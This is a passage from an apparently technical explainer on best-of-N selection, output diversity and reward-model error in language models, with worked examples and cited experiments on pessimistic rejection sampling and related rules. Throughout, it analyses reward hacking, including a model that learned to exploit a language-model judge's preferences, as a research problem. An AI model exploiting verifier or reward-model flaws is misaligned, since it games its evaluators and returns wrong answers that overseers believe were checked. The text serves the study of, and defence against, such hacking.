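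d'Aliberti and colleagues use replay, storing one example of each correct solution the model finds and continuing to train on all of them equally, however rare they are. With a model of 0.5 billion parameters, their main version raised pass@8 by 90% relative to a standard form of GRPO and nearly doubled the effective number of solutions. Replay can't preserve solutions the model never finds, but *ROAM-GRPO* (2026) aims to produce new ones. Once the model solves a problem reliably, the method prompts it with its usual solution to get a different approach to train on.

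Lochab and colleagues added a penalty for uneven use of correct solutions, which raised pass@64 by up to 10 points on a set of competition problems.

Rewarding diversity can fail if the measure is wrong. Lee and colleagues tested a method that rewards varied wording. With Qwen2.5-3B, it raised pass@32 to 65.9%, slightly above plain GRPO, but produced fewer distinct approaches (1.52 versus 1.79). When they instead rewarded approaches that a language-model judge considered different, the model learned to exploit the judge's preferences without broadening its approaches.

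## Does low diversity make reward hacking more likely?

Low diversity increases the risk of reward hacking when a model repeats a wrong answer in many wordings and the verifier scores each one separately. But it reduces the risk from rare answers that the verifier overrates, because a model with few distinct answers seldom produces them. No published experiment seems to separate these effects cleanly, so the claim rests on derivation and indirect evidence.

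### Two models with the same accuracy

Suppose two models each have a single-sample accuracy of 30%. The diverse model is right 30% of the time on every prompt. The collapsed model is always right on 30% of prompts and always wrong on the rest. The verifier accepts 90% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones, and the system returns a random accepted answer, or nothing if the verifier accepts none.

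The diverse model returns a wrong answer with probability (0.07/0.34)(1 − 0.66^N), by the success formula. The collapsed model returns a wrong answer whenever the verifier accepts at least one of its answers to a prompt it can't solve, which happens with probability 0.7(1 − 0.9^N).

| Samples | Diverse, correct | Diverse, wrong | Collapsed, correct | Collapsed, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 7% | 27% | 7% |
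| 10 | 78% | 20% | 30% | 46% |
| Limit | 79% | 21% | 30% | 70% |

The models score the same when tested with one sample per prompt. With ten samples, the collapsed model returns more than twice as many wrong answers, because on the prompts it fails, every sample is wrong and the verifier has no correct answer to choose.

The collapsed model's accuracy still rises from 27% to 30% and stays there, while wrong answers replace cases where the system would have returned nothing. Whether this counts as reward hacking depends on how harmful a wrong answer is. If it is no worse than returning nothing, the result is a plateau. If it subtracts as much value as a correct answer adds, going from one sample to ten lowers the collapsed model's average value from +0.20 to −0.16 and raises the diverse model's from +0.20 to +0.58.

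### Exact duplicates and near-duplicates

The calculation assumes that the verifier has an independent chance of wrongly accepting each sample, even when the model repeats itself. The next table drops that assumption and shows how often the collapsed model returns a wrong answer when the verifier's average false-positive rate is still 10%.

| Verdicts on a repeated wrong answer | 1 sample | 10 samples | 100 samples |
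|---|---|---|---|
| Independent each time | 7% | 46% | 70% |
| Error rate varies between prompts | 7% | 24% | 40% |
| Always the same | 7% | 7% | 7% |

The middle row uses the spread of false-positive rates that Iyengar assumes in simulations, where nearly half the prompts have a rate below 1% and a few have a very high one. The diverse model then returns a wrong answer about 14% of the time at large N, so the collapsed model is still worse. In the last row, the samples are exact duplicates and the verifier is deterministic, so accuracy stays flat as N grows and reward hacking doesn't increase.

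Which row applies depends on the verifier as well as the model. Unit tests give the same result for two programs that behave identically, even if their variable names differ. Reward models' scores depend on wording, as Fein and colleagues found when they added a phrase expressing doubt to correct answers. A language-model judge whose output is partly random can even score identical text differently.

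Whether repeats are exact or near-duplicates also depends on the task. Long answers rarely repeat word for word, so their repeats are mostly near-duplicates. Exact duplicates are common on small, structured problems, such as the graph colourings on which GPT-5.6 Sol repeated itself 95% of the time.

A developer can tell which case applies by rewording wrong answers and checking whether the verifier's verdicts change. *reWordBench* (2025) provides 28 transformations for testing reward models this way, including paraphrases.

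In *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*, Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026) sampled short movements from a robot-control model and used a simulator with deliberate errors to choose between them. In one test, the system could choose only movements that the simulator predicted to be safe. When the predicted positions of objects contained random errors, the system chose an unsafe movement 95 times with five candidates and 161 times with 75. This supports the premise that more candidates give the system more chances to choose a bad one, but it doesn't test the claim about diversity, because the experiment didn't vary how similar the candidates were.

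### Fewer distinct answers, fewer outliers

When the verifier ranks answers, low diversity protects against reward hacking. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that best-of-N can return only what the base model produces, so its chance of finding a rare exploit depends on how likely the model is to write it and how many samples the system draws.

Suppose one answer in a thousand is wrong but scores above all the rest. A model that never repeats an answer produces at least one such answer on 9.5% of prompts with 100 samples and on 63% with 1,000. A model that can give only five answers per prompt, chosen at random from the same pool, can produce one on only 0.5% of prompts, however many samples it draws.

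Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) prove a general version of this in *Whether or Where?*. If a verifier is unreliable only within the top share δ of its scores, this changes average quality by at most N × δ times the full range of quality. A fault in the top 0.1% therefore has little effect with ten samples but may have a large one with a thousand. When answers repeat, the number of distinct answers limits how far into the top scores selection can reach.

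The divergence measure that Gao and colleagues used shows the same limit. If a model has 20 equally likely answers, selection can at most return the same one every time, which gives a divergence of log 20, or 3.0 nats. Choosing from about 54 samples that are all different gives the same divergence. In the earlier illustration of their curve, true reward peaked at about 1,400 samples, so this model would never reach the decline.

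If a model has collapsed completely, ranking more samples cannot lower its accuracy. In the earlier example where wrong answers had the wider spread of scores, a model that was right half the time on every prompt reached 63% accuracy with ten samples and fell to 6% with 10,000. A collapsed model that is always right on half the prompts and always wrong on the rest stays at 50% however many samples are drawn, because its samples for each prompt are either all right or all wrong.

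This protection depends on which answers the model still produces after training. If developers trained the model against the same verifier, or one with similar biases, those answers may be the ones the verifier overrates. Exploits are then common, so a few samples are enough to find one.

Low diversity is therefore most harmful when verifier errors are common, the verdict depends on wording, and the model produces no correct answers. It protects most against reward hacking when overrated answers are rare, N is large, and a more varied model would have produced correct answers, only for an overrated wrong answer to be selected over them. This protection matters when wrong answers' scores vary more widely than correct answers' scores, which is Yano and colleagues' condition for hacking.

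Gui and colleagues rarely found such faults at the top of the scale. Across 65 combinations of task and reward model, with 32 answers per prompt, the few failures were all in code generation. They also drew 256 answers per problem on GSM8K and 500 MATH problems and scored them with four reward models. When the reward models were given both question and answer, none showed a statistically supported decline. One that was given only the answers did best at four samples on MATH and lost six points by 256. At these sample sizes, losing correct answers is usually a bigger problem than finding overrated ones.

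### The closest direct tests

A clean test would vary the model's diversity while holding its single-sample accuracy and the verifier fixed, and track proxy and true reward as N grows. The closest experiment is in *Inference-Aware Fine-Tuning for Best-of-N Sampling in Large Language Models* (Chow, Tennenholtz and colleagues, 2024), which varied sampling temperature and N together on MATH problems. Raising the temperature makes unlikely words more probable. Google's small Gemma 2B model wrote the answers, and a second Gemma 2B, trained to predict whether an answer was correct, picked one.

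Coverage rose with N, as did the best temperature for coverage. But at most temperatures, the accuracy of the chosen answers eventually fell as N grew, and it fell faster at higher temperatures. At very low temperatures, accuracy improved with N. The 9-billion-parameter versions of the model and verifier showed the same pattern with a smaller decline.

This result is evidence against the claim, since the more varied samples led to more hacking. But a higher temperature also makes individual answers worse, so the experiment can't separate the effect of variety from that of poor quality. Chow and colleagues suggest that the verifier wrongly gave high scores to some of the random outputs produced at high temperature. The verifier was trained on another model's solutions, from Gemini 1.5 Flash, so high-temperature answers may also have been less similar to its training data.

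In their training experiments, training Gemma 2B to produce correct answers that the verifier selects helped more than training it to produce additional correct answers. One method rewarded the model for producing at least one correct answer in a set, which raised pass@32 from 60% to 67%. Another had the verifier choose an answer during training and rewarded the model if that answer was correct. This hardly changed pass@32, but it raised best-of-32 accuracy from 26.8% to 30.8%, substantially more than the first method did.

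Evidence from image generation favours diversity but is also indirect. *Flash-BoN* (2026) describes a method that quickly generates draft images and selects among them. Its candidates were more varied than those of guided search methods, and its results were better. The method can also generate more candidates in the same time, so variety may not explain the whole advantage. *Flash-BoN* also warns that when one model both selects and evaluates the images, its scores can improve without any gain in quality.

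### Raising the temperature

With a perfect verifier, the best temperature for a single problem is the one that gives the highest solve rate, regardless of N, as *When Does the Best Sampling Temperature Rise with the Budget?* (2026) explains. The best temperature for a whole benchmark can rise with N because easy problems soon reach full coverage and the remaining gains come from hard ones. The paper proves that it rises if a higher temperature helps proportionally more on problems with lower solve rates. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) gives a similar explanation for why harder problems favour higher temperatures.

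An imperfect verifier greatly reduces this benefit. Suppose a higher temperature lowers the solve rate on an easy problem from 90% to 70% and raises it on a hard one from 1% to 3%. With 50 samples, average coverage rises from 70% to 89%, but with the verifier from the first example, average accuracy rises only from 54% to 59%, because most accepted answers to the hard problem are still wrong.

Temperature also has to stay within a useful range. *Test-Time Scaling with Diffusion Language Models via Reward-Guided Stitching* (2026), which builds solutions from the best-scoring steps of several attempts, found that moderate to high diversity worked best. Attempts were similar when the temperature was too low, and each attempt got worse when it was too high. Using several temperatures at once can help, but *One Temperature to Rule Them All?* (2026) found that overdoing this does much more harm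 than underdoing it.

A more targeted approach varies the plan but keeps the execution careful. *Intent Factored Generation* (2025) samples a short statement of intent at a high temperature, then the answer at a lower one. In an instruction-following test, this gave a higher reward for the same variety in wording, and the gain exceeded 25% at some levels of variety. On another benchmark, using two temperatures made no difference.

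### Varied prompts

Changing the prompt can help when a model fails under one phrasing but not another. Suppose phrasing A solves the first of two problems half the time and never solves the second, while phrasing B does the reverse. Ten attempts per problem with either phrasing alone give average coverage of 50%, but five attempts with each give 97%. Single-sample accuracy is 25% in both cases.

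Varied prompts also raise the precision ceiling in this example. With the same verifier, the average ceiling is 45% for one phrasing, because every accepted answer to one of the problems is wrong. With both phrasings, it rises to 75% because the samples now include correct answers to both problems, which is the reverse of what happens in collapse.

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Sampling Diversity in Scaling LLM Inference*, tested several ways to vary prompts. In the most successful method, four language models suggested ideas for solving a problem, and GPT-4o-mini received one of these ideas for each attempt.

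| Benchmark | Pass@100, same prompt | Pass@100, varied ideas |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (multiple choice) | 78.5% | 87.0% |
| MATH | 73.0% | 79.0% |
| HumanEval | 90.9% | 95.1% |

Some of the MMLU-Pro gain may come from more varied guessing. The ideas also had to be relevant, since ideas for baking recipes didn't help with mathematics or code. Repeating the question word for word didn't help either.

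Wang and colleagues report that the gains persist when a language model is the verifier, but their evaluations can't detect reward hacking. For mathematics, the model picked its ten highest-rated answers, and the system succeeded if any of them was correct. For code, a program counted as correct if it passed at least one of ten tests that the model had written, so success was measured with the verifier's own tests.

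### Coordinated reasoning paths

Independent samples can all try the same approach. In *Planned Test-Time Scaling with Coordinated Reasoning Paths* (Wu, Bai and colleagues, 2026), a planner writes four different outlines in one pass, and a reasoning model then follows each outline separately. With a larger budget, the method repeats this process. The planner is a pretrained model because reasoning models tended to start solving the problem instead of listing alternatives.

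The table shows results for Qwen3-1.7B on three years of problems from AIME, a US mathematics competition.

| Method | Pass@1 | Pass@64 |
|---|---|---|
| Independent samples | 25.4% | 53.3% |
| Untrained planner | 25.2% | 57.8% |
| Planner trained to raise coverage | 27.5% | 62.2% |

The untrained planner barely changed single-sample accuracy, so its gain came from attempts that overlapped less. The trained planner raised pass@64 by up to 13.4 points across the five benchmarks tested. The reasoning model followed the planner's outline about 70% of the time.

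In theory, coordination can raise coverage even further. If each attempt succeeds 10% of the time, ten independent attempts give 65% coverage, while ten attempts coordinated so that exactly one always succeeds give 100%. Wu and colleagues measured only coverage, but with the verifier from the first example, this 35-point gain would raise accuracy from 43% to 59% and reduce the share of wrong answers returned from 43% to 37%.

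A model can also coordinate its attempts without planning them. In *Vector Policy Optimization*, Bahlous-Boldi, Puri and colleagues (2026) train a model to write several complete answers in one pass, so that each can differ from those before it. The set gets a higher reward if its answers excel in different ways, such as by passing different software tests. When the reward used one fixed score, diversity stopped improving early in training, even though the model was still asked for several answers. The main results assume selection by the true reward, so they don't show what an imperfect verifier would choose.

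### Mixing models

Mixing Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-7B gained only 1.6 points on MATH, rather than the 5 expected if their failures were independent, because the two models tend to fail on the same problems. Iyengar found that their solve rates correlated at 0.80, and that on 38 of the 128 problems, both models succeeded less than 5% of the time.

More elaborate systems also have this problem. All 175 software agents failed on the same 26 of the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified, and 67 of the issues were each solved by fewer than 5% of the agents.

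A second model is useful if it does better on the problems that the first fails on every attempt. Iyengar's condition for a perfect verifier formalizes this by weighting each problem by (1 − p)^N, the chance that the first model fails N times. A second model with lower average accuracy can still meet the condition if it is stronger on the problems that the first usually fails.

Mixing answers from different models can also create a new problem if the reward model scores one model's answers higher whether they are right or wrong. It may then rank that model's mistakes above another model's correct answers, so developers need to test it on the mixed pool.

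### Why diversity can hurt majority voting

Wang and colleagues point out that a majority vote picks the most common answer, so variety can hurt by making the correct answer less common than a wrong one.

Suppose a model gives the correct answer 45% of the time and one wrong answer 35% of the time. With enough samples, voting returns the correct answer. If varied prompts reduce the correct answer's share to 32% and leave the wrong answer's at 35%, voting then returns the wrong answer, even though 16 samples include the correct one more than 99% of the time.

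Variety helps voting when it splits the votes for a popular wrong answer. If 45% of a model's samples give the same wrong answer and 35% give the correct one, spreading the wrong votes over many different answers lets the correct one win. But on MATH, Wang and colleagues found that varied prompts did not consistently improve voting accuracy.

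## How does pessimistic rejection sampling work, and what does it achieve?

Pessimistic rejection sampling chooses an answer at random, favouring high scores, but limits how much more likely any answer can be than under the base model. An overrated answer that the base model rarely writes therefore stays rare, however many samples the system draws. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method as InferenceTimePessimism. In the paper's experiments, it prevented most of the damage that a weak reward model did at large N. With stronger reward models, plain best-of-N usually scored slightly higher.

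### Reward error and the coverage coefficient

Huang and colleagues analyse one prompt at a time. They measure the reward model's quality by its mean squared error on typical samples:

ε² = average of (score − true reward)² over the base model's answers.

An answer that the model gives once in ten thousand samples adds almost nothing to ε², even if its score is badly wrong.

The coverage coefficient C compares the base model with a policy that answers well, where a policy is any rule that gives each possible answer a probability:

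C = average of (good policy's probability ÷ base model's probability) over the good policy's answers.

A high coefficient means poor coverage, where the base model rarely gives answers that the good policy gives often. If the good policy is the base model restricted to its correct answers, every ratio is 1/p, where p is the solve rate. A problem that the model solves 10% of the time then has C = 10.

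Huang and colleagues prove that, when C is at least 16, every selection rule has cases where it falls short of the good policy's true reward by at least a quarter of √(Cε²), no matter how many samples it draws.

### Why N can't control both search and caution

With rewards between 0 and 1, and leaving out constants and logarithms, the shortfall of best-of-N is at most about

C/N + √(Nε²).

The term C/N accounts for searching too little, since a small sample may contain no good answer. The term √(Nε²) accounts for errors in the reward model. Best-of-N returns any given answer at most N times as often as the base model does, because the answer must appear among the N samples. The mean squared error of the returned answer's score is therefore at most Nε², and the average error is at most √(Nε²).

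The table shows both terms for C = 10 and ε = 0.01.

| Samples | Search term | Error term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.03 | 1.03 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.32 | 0.33 |
| 10,000 | 0.001 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The lowest total is 0.19, at about 160 samples, while √(Cε²) is 0.03. N is the only setting in best-of-N, so raising it to search more widely also allows more exploitation of the reward model's errors.

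A tighter mathematical analysis would not remove this weakness. Huang and colleagues construct cases with small C in which best-of-N falls short by about ε^(2/3) at best, although a shortfall of about ε is achievable. If ε is 0.001, best-of-N falls short by about 0.01, when about 0.001 is achievable.

The gap nearly disappears when answers are either right or wrong. Every correct answer then has the same ratio, 1/p, and the search term shrinks exponentially with N instead of as 1/N. In the example, the lowest total falls from 0.19 to about 0.08.

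Best-of-N has this stronger guarantee only when the largest ratio is small, not just the average one. Suppose a good policy gives one answer 99.9% of the time and another 0.1% of the time, while the base model gives the first half the time and the second one time in a million. The ratio for the second answer is 1,000, but the average ratio, C, is only about 3 because the good policy seldom gives that answer.

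### How the algorithm chooses an answer

InferenceTimePessimism has two settings, the number of samples N and a caution parameter β. It works as follows:

1. Draw N answers from the base model and score them.
2. Give each answer the weight max(0, (score − λ)/β), choosing the threshold λ so that the weights average 1.
3. Draw up to N more answers, one at a time. Accept each with a probability equal to its weight divided by the largest weight any answer could have.
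4. Return the first accepted answer. If the algorithm accepts none, return one further sample from the base model.

The algorithm first sets λ to the mean score minus β, which is correct if every answer has a positive weight. If any scores fall below λ, it drops the lowest-scoring answers and recalculates λ until every remaining score is above it.

The probability that the method returns an answer is the base model's probability of generating it multiplied by the answer's weight. If an answer has weight 9 and makes up 1% of the base model's output, the method returns it 9% of the time. The weight depends only on the score, so the method doesn't detect unusual answers. It protects against rare ones because a small probability multiplied by a limited weight is still small.

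### An example with 100 samples

Suppose the first step produces 100 answers to a problem. Seventy are wrong and score 0.5, 29 are correct and score 0.7, and one is wrong but scores 1.0, the maximum. Best-of-N picks the highest-scoring answer, so it returns the wrong answer that scored 1.0.

For β = 0.2, the mean score is 0.563, so λ is 0.363 and every answer has a positive weight. The outlier's weight is (1 − 0.363)/0.2, or about 3.2, which gives it a 3% chance. For β = 0.05, λ is 0.513 at first, which is above the 70 low scores. The algorithm drops those answers and recomputes λ as 0.543.

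| Answers | β = 0.2 | β = 0.05 | β = 0.01 | Best-of-N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 wrong, score 0.5 | 48% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 29 correct, score 0.7 | 49% | 91% | 68% | 0% |
| 1 wrong, score 1.0 | 3% | 9% | 32% | 100% |

These percentages assume that the second batch comes from the same mix of answers and that the algorithm accepts one of them. With a large β, the algorithm makes too little use of the scores, while with a small β it gives the outlier too much weight. The chance of a correct answer is highest, at 92%, when β is about 0.063. When β is 0.003 or below, only the outlier has a positive weight.

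If the sample grows to 10,000 and the mix stays the same, the percentages for each β don't change. Best-of-N's accuracy, by contrast, peaks at 88% with ten samples and falls to 37% with 100 and almost zero with 1,000, averaged over fresh samples from this mix. A developer who happened to choose N = 10 would lose only four points compared with the best pessimistic setting.

Less caution also requires more samples. The second batch takes about three draws on average for β = 0.2, nine for β = 0.05 and 32 for β = 0.01.

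### The chi-squared penalty

The weights come from a trade-off between high scores and staying close to the base model. They maximise

average score − β × D,

where D is half the average of (weight − 1)² over the base model's answers. This is the chi-squared divergence, with the factor of one half that Huang and colleagues use. Increasing an answer's weight raises the average score in proportion to its score, but each further increase costs more. The two effects balance when the weight equals (score − λ)/β, and an answer that would need a negative weight gets zero.

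The divergence D also equals (C′ − 1)/2, where C′ is the coverage coefficient computed for the selection rule instead of the good policy. A rule that always returns an answer making up 1% of the base model's output has C′ = 100 and D = 49.5. With β = 0.05, the penalty is about 2.5, more than any answer can gain when scores run from 0 to 1.

Squaring the weights matches the analysis's use of squared reward error. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average error in the returned answer's score is at most √(C′ε²), so limiting C′ limits how much selection can magnify a small error on typical samples. The method is called pessimistic because it discounts high scores that it could reach only by moving far from the base model. Unlike per-answer uncertainty penalties, it needs no separate estimate of how reliable each score is.

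A penalty on KL divergence protects less against outliers because it makes the weights grow exponentially with the score. In the example with 100 samples, even the best KL penalty gives the correct answers only a 54% chance. Huang and colleagues also note that rejection sampling may need about exp(1/β) samples with a KL penalty, compared with roughly 1/β with their penalty. For β = 0.05, that is about 485 million samples compared with 20.

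### What "scaling-monotonic" guarantees

For any fixed β, once N is somewhat larger than 1/β, the shortfall of InferenceTimePessimism is at most about

√(Cε²) + βC + ε²/β.

The term βC is the loss from caution, and ε²/β is the loss from trusting the scores. None of the terms contains N, so more samples can't weaken the guarantee. The best β is ε/√C, which makes all three terms equal and brings the total within a constant factor of the theoretical limit.

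In the earlier case with C = 10 and ε = 0.01, the best β is about 0.003, which gives a total of 0.09 and requires about 320 samples. This total is about half of best-of-N's general bound of 0.19, but no better than its bound of 0.08 for right-or-wrong answers. These figures leave out constants, so small differences between them mean little.

Huang and colleagues call their method scaling-monotonic, meaning that its performance stays at or above a guaranteed level as N grows. They explain in a footnote that performance may still decline with N if it starts out above that level.

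*Best-of-Majority* (Di, Ji and colleagues, 2025) defines the idea formally. A method is scaling-monotonic if, for a fixed C and any target shortfall, its shortfall stays below the target at every sufficiently large N, provided that the reward model's error is small enough. Best-of-N is not scaling-monotonic because, at any fixed error above zero, drawing enough samples can produce an overrated answer. Majority voting is not scaling-monotonic either, even if a perfect reward model weights the votes, because a rare correct answer can still lose.

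A developer still has to choose β without knowing C or ε. The advantage over tuning N is that the developer can set β once and then make N as large as the budget allows.

### Experiments with real reward models

Huang and colleagues tested the method on GSM8K, MATH, and college mathematics and chemistry questions from the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU. They generated answers with five small open models, including Mistral-7B and two versions of Phi-3. The four reward models ranged in size from OASST (1.4 billion parameters) to ArmoRM (about 8 billion). For each prompt, they generated about 20,000 answers and repeatedly drew smaller sets from them.

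The table shows the results for Mistral-7B as the relative change from its single-sample accuracy, so +100% means accuracy doubled. Best-of-N used 8,192 samples, and the pessimistic method could use up to that many.

| Reward model | GSM8K, pessimism | GSM8K, best-of-N | MATH, pessimism | MATH, best-of-N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OASST | +4% | −12% | +10% | −20% |
| Gemma-RM | +25% | +22% | +46% | +47% |
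| Llama-RM | +57% | +58% | +130% | +133% |
| ArmoRM | +53% | +64% | +91% | +102% |

Pessimism helped most with OASST, the weakest reward model. With OASST, best-of-N was less accurate than a single sample in nine of the 11 combinations of base model and task tested across four base models. Pessimism was less accurate than a single sample in three, by about 2% or less.

With the two largest reward models, best-of-N had the higher average in 14 of 22 comparisons. Most of these differences were within the margin of error, but best-of-N's ten-point lead on GSM8K with ArmoRM was not.

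The comparison also favours pessimism because Huang and colleagues used the best β for each combination but kept N at 8,192 for best-of-N. A very large β makes the method almost the same as drawing a single sample, so with the best β it should rarely do much worse than a single sample. Its small gains with OASST mainly show that it avoided harm. We can't infer much from them about whether it would beat best-of-N with a well-chosen N, and Huang and colleagues describe the two as similar when N is properly tuned.

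They suspect that right-or-wrong grading explains this similarity, since their theory predicts near-optimal results for tuned best-of-N in that setting. Pessimism might have a clearer advantage if the true reward also reflected the quality of a proof, but they left that test to future work. A small trial on AlpacaEval 2.0, where GPT-4o-mini judged open-ended answers to 128 questions, was too noisy to show which method was better.

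Caution can be unnecessary. When Gemma-2-2B answered one GSM8K problem, ArmoRM gave its highest scores only to correct answers, so best-of-N always chooses correctly on that problem once N is large enough. Gui and colleagues prove that, for rewards with an upper limit, best-of-N approaches the highest possible true reward as N grows if the reward model's errors are normally distributed and independent of quality. A fixed limit on selection then gives up part of the gain.

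In practice, the algorithm didn't fully prevent accuracy from declining as N grew. When β was small, it sometimes accepted no answer and, in the experiments, then fell back on best-of-N, so accuracy dipped. Avoiding the decline entirely usually required tuning β.

In *Best-of-Tails*, Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026) separately compared the methods on the same three benchmarks, using up to 1,024 samples. Best-of-N typically improved and then declined, while pessimism avoided the decline but stopped improving early. They found the same pattern on AlpacaFarm, a test of human preferences in which another reward model supplied the "true" reward.

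However, Hsu and colleagues' formula for pessimism has no threshold λ and weights each answer in proportion to its score. In the example with 100 samples, a correct answer would be chosen only 36% of the time, compared with up to 92% for the original method. If their experiments used this formula, it may explain part of the early plateau.

### Win rate and a simpler rule

Sriraman and Block argue in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) that the case against best-of-N depends on the choice of measures. Block is also an author of the 2025 paper. Developers usually train reward models on comparisons between answers. Best-of-N uses only the order of the scores, so multiplying every score by ten changes the mean squared error but not the answer that best-of-N returns.

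In the example with 100 samples, ε² is 0.21 if correct answers have a true reward of 1 and wrong ones 0. The outlier accounts for only 0.01 of that, and the rest comes from scores of 0.5 and 0.7, which aren't close to 0 and 1. Since C is about 3.4, √(Cε²) is 0.85. This is more than the 0.71 by which a random sample from the base model falls short of always being correct, so the guarantee is useless here even though the method works well.

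Sriraman and Block instead measure how often the scores and the true rewards rank two random answers differently, counting a tie in only one of them as half an error. In the example, this pairwise error is just 1.3%. They judge a selection rule by its win rate, the chance that its answer beats a random answer from the base model, counting a tie as half a win.

For this measure, best-of-N with a well-chosen N is optimal up to a logarithmic factor. Its shortfall is at most about

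N × pairwise error + excess,

where the excess is the part of the good policy's probability that lies above roughly N times the base model's. No selection rule that works by sampling and scoring can guarantee much better than the lowest value of this sum. Best-of-N can still decline if N is too large, since the first term keeps growing.

When answers are either right or wrong, each extra point of accuracy adds half a point of win rate, so the two measures rank methods in the same order. The rankings can differ when quality has many levels. Win rate counts a slightly worse answer and a disastrous one as the same single loss, so it is a poor measure where rare answers can do severe harm.

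To prevent the decline, Sriraman and Block propose drawing N answers and returning one at random from the top-scoring 1/M. With M = 10, the top tenth of the 100 answers contains the outlier and nine correct answers, so the system returns a correct answer 90% of the time.

| M | Answers in the top group | Chance of a correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50 | 58% |
| 4 | 25 | 96% |
| 10 | 10 | 90% |
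| 100 | 1 | 0% |

At large N, pessimistic rejection sampling works like an accept/reject verifier that passes one answer in M, so accuracy levels off at that verifier's precision ceiling. The proven bound on the shortfall in win rate has the same form as for best-of-N, with M in place of N, plus a term of about 1/N. The bound also extends to win rates against a different model, but it is weaker if that model often gives answers that the base model rarely gives.

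The rule is easier to run than InferenceTimePessimism because it needs neither λ nor a second round of sampling. Sriraman and Block also prove that the chi-squared method's win-rate shortfall can be any number of times larger than this rule's, even when both use their best settings. Their proofs use constructed cases, so they don't show how often this happens with real reward models. M needs tuning, as N does. Sriraman and Block expect best-of-N to remain the main method wherever a decline at large N isn't a concern.

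### When the wrong answer is common

All these limits depend on typical answers being safer to trust than rare ones. This can fail when a low-diversity model repeats the same wrong answer.

Suppose 95 of 100 samples give the same wrong answer and the other five give the correct one. A policy that always returns the wrong answer barely departs from the base model, with C′ = 1/0.95, or about 1.05. For β = 0.2, its chi-squared penalty is about 0.005. The penalty would be 9.9 for a policy that always returns an answer found in only 1% of samples.

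The table shows how often each rule returns the correct answer in two cases. In one, the common wrong answer scores 0.8 and the correct answer scores 0.6. In the other, the scores are swapped.

| Selection rule | Wrong answer scores higher | Correct answer scores higher |
|---|---|---|
| One random sample | 5% | 5% |
| Best-of-N | 0% | 100% |
| Random pick from the top tenth | 0% | 50% |
| Pessimism, β = 0.05 | 0% | 24% |

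If the verifier scores the common wrong answer highest, pessimism can't correct the error. Even with an extremely large β, the system would return that answer 95% of the time, as the base model does. If the verifier scores a rare answer highest and is right, caution does harm because it makes the system less likely to return the correct answer. Lowering β to 0.01 or raising M to 20 would fix this case, but would also give more weight to a rare overrated answer on another prompt.

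Wachi and colleagues prove a general version of this limit for safety filters. If a share k of the answers that pass the filter is unsafe, a selection rule with coverage coefficient C′ relative to those answers can change that share by at most

√((C′ − 1)k(1 − k)).

With C′ = 2, selection could raise an unsafe share of 1% to at most 11%, however many samples the system draws. If half of the accepted answers are unsafe, the same limit allows the share to reach 100%. Wachi and colleagues also warn that, depending on the reward model, chi-squared selection may be no safer than best-of-N.

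The same inequality applies to correct answers. If they make up 1% of the samples, a rule with C′ = 2 can return a correct answer at most 11% of the time, even with a perfect verifier. Returning one every time requires C′ = 100.

If the base model never gives a correct answer, as on prompts where the collapsed model fails, C is infinite, and a selection rule can only change which wrong answer the system returns.

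## Which other selection rules limit reward hacking?

Pessimistic rejection sampling and the top-quantile rule restrict all rare answers, whether they are good or the verifier has overrated them. Other rules are more selective because they use extra information, such as the reward model's internal features, a set of labelled answers, or how often a final answer recurs. Most of these rules reduce the damage that a weak reward model does at large N. Fewer beat best-of-N with a well-chosen N, and usually only by a few points.

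### Penalising unfamiliar answers

Reward models tend to be least reliable on answers unlike those in their training data. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, detect such answers with a second, smaller network, the predictor. It learns to reproduce the numbers that one of the reward model's layers computes on the way to a score. The predictor trains only on typical answers from the base model, so its error is small on familiar kinds of answer and large on unusual ones. The selection rule, called caution, subtracts a multiple of the squared prediction error from each answer's reward score and returns the answer with the highest result.

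Training the predictor takes prompts but no labels. Computing the penalty costs about as much as computing the reward score.

Yu and colleagues drew up to 512 answers per problem from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and scored them with OASST, the weakest reward model in Huang and colleagues' experiments. They trained the predictor only on GSM8K, so MATH-500 (500 MATH problems) and BIG-Bench Hard (difficult reasoning tasks) test it on unfamiliar prompts. "Best N" is the number of samples at which each method was most accurate.

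| Selection by | GSM8K, best N | GSM8K, N = 512 | MATH-500, best N | MATH-500, N = 512 | BIG-Bench Hard, best N | BIG-Bench Hard, N = 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward score | 79.3% | 71.5% | 11.5% | 8.5% | 17.3% | 1.7% |
| Penalty alone | 81.3% | 80.3% | 13.6% | 11.9% | 22.9% | 22.1% |
| Both | 82.6% | 81.1% | 12.3% | 10.1% | 18.5% | 11.0% |

On GSM8K at N = 512, combining the reward score with the penalty beats the penalty alone by less than a point, so most of the gain comes from choosing typical answers. On the other two benchmarks, adding the reward score makes the choice worse. The answer that OASST scores highest among 512 on a BIG-Bench Hard problem is almost always wrong, so its highest scores there are evidence against an answer. Yu and colleagues attribute this to problems much harder than the reward model's training data, where it relies on surface features that only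 look like quality.

These results show that caution can rescue selection from a bad reward model. They say little about whether it would help a good one.

Some of the penalty's gain may come from favouring correctly formatted answers. For a problem about laundry, OASST ranked a long, step-by-step but wrong solution first out of 1,000. With the penalty, it dropped to 996th. The solution had also ignored an instruction to give the final number in a set format, which Yu and colleagues think made it look unusual.

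A more accurate predictor can lower final accuracy. On GSM8K, the predictors that reproduced the features most closely gave final accuracies of 78% to 80%, while simpler ones gave 81% to 82%. A very accurate predictor also has low error on unusual answers, so its error no longer distinguishes them from typical ones. The choice of features matters more. When the predictor learned the features of a randomly initialised network instead, final accuracy never exceeded 75%.

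Caution, like pessimistic rejection sampling, doesn't help when a low-diversity model keeps giving the same wrong answer, because the penalty on a typical answer is small.

### Softening the choice

Soft best-of-N draws N answers and returns one at random, with probability proportional to

exp(γ × score),

where γ is the strength of selection. At γ = 0 every answer has the same chance, and as γ grows the rule turns into ordinary best-of-N.

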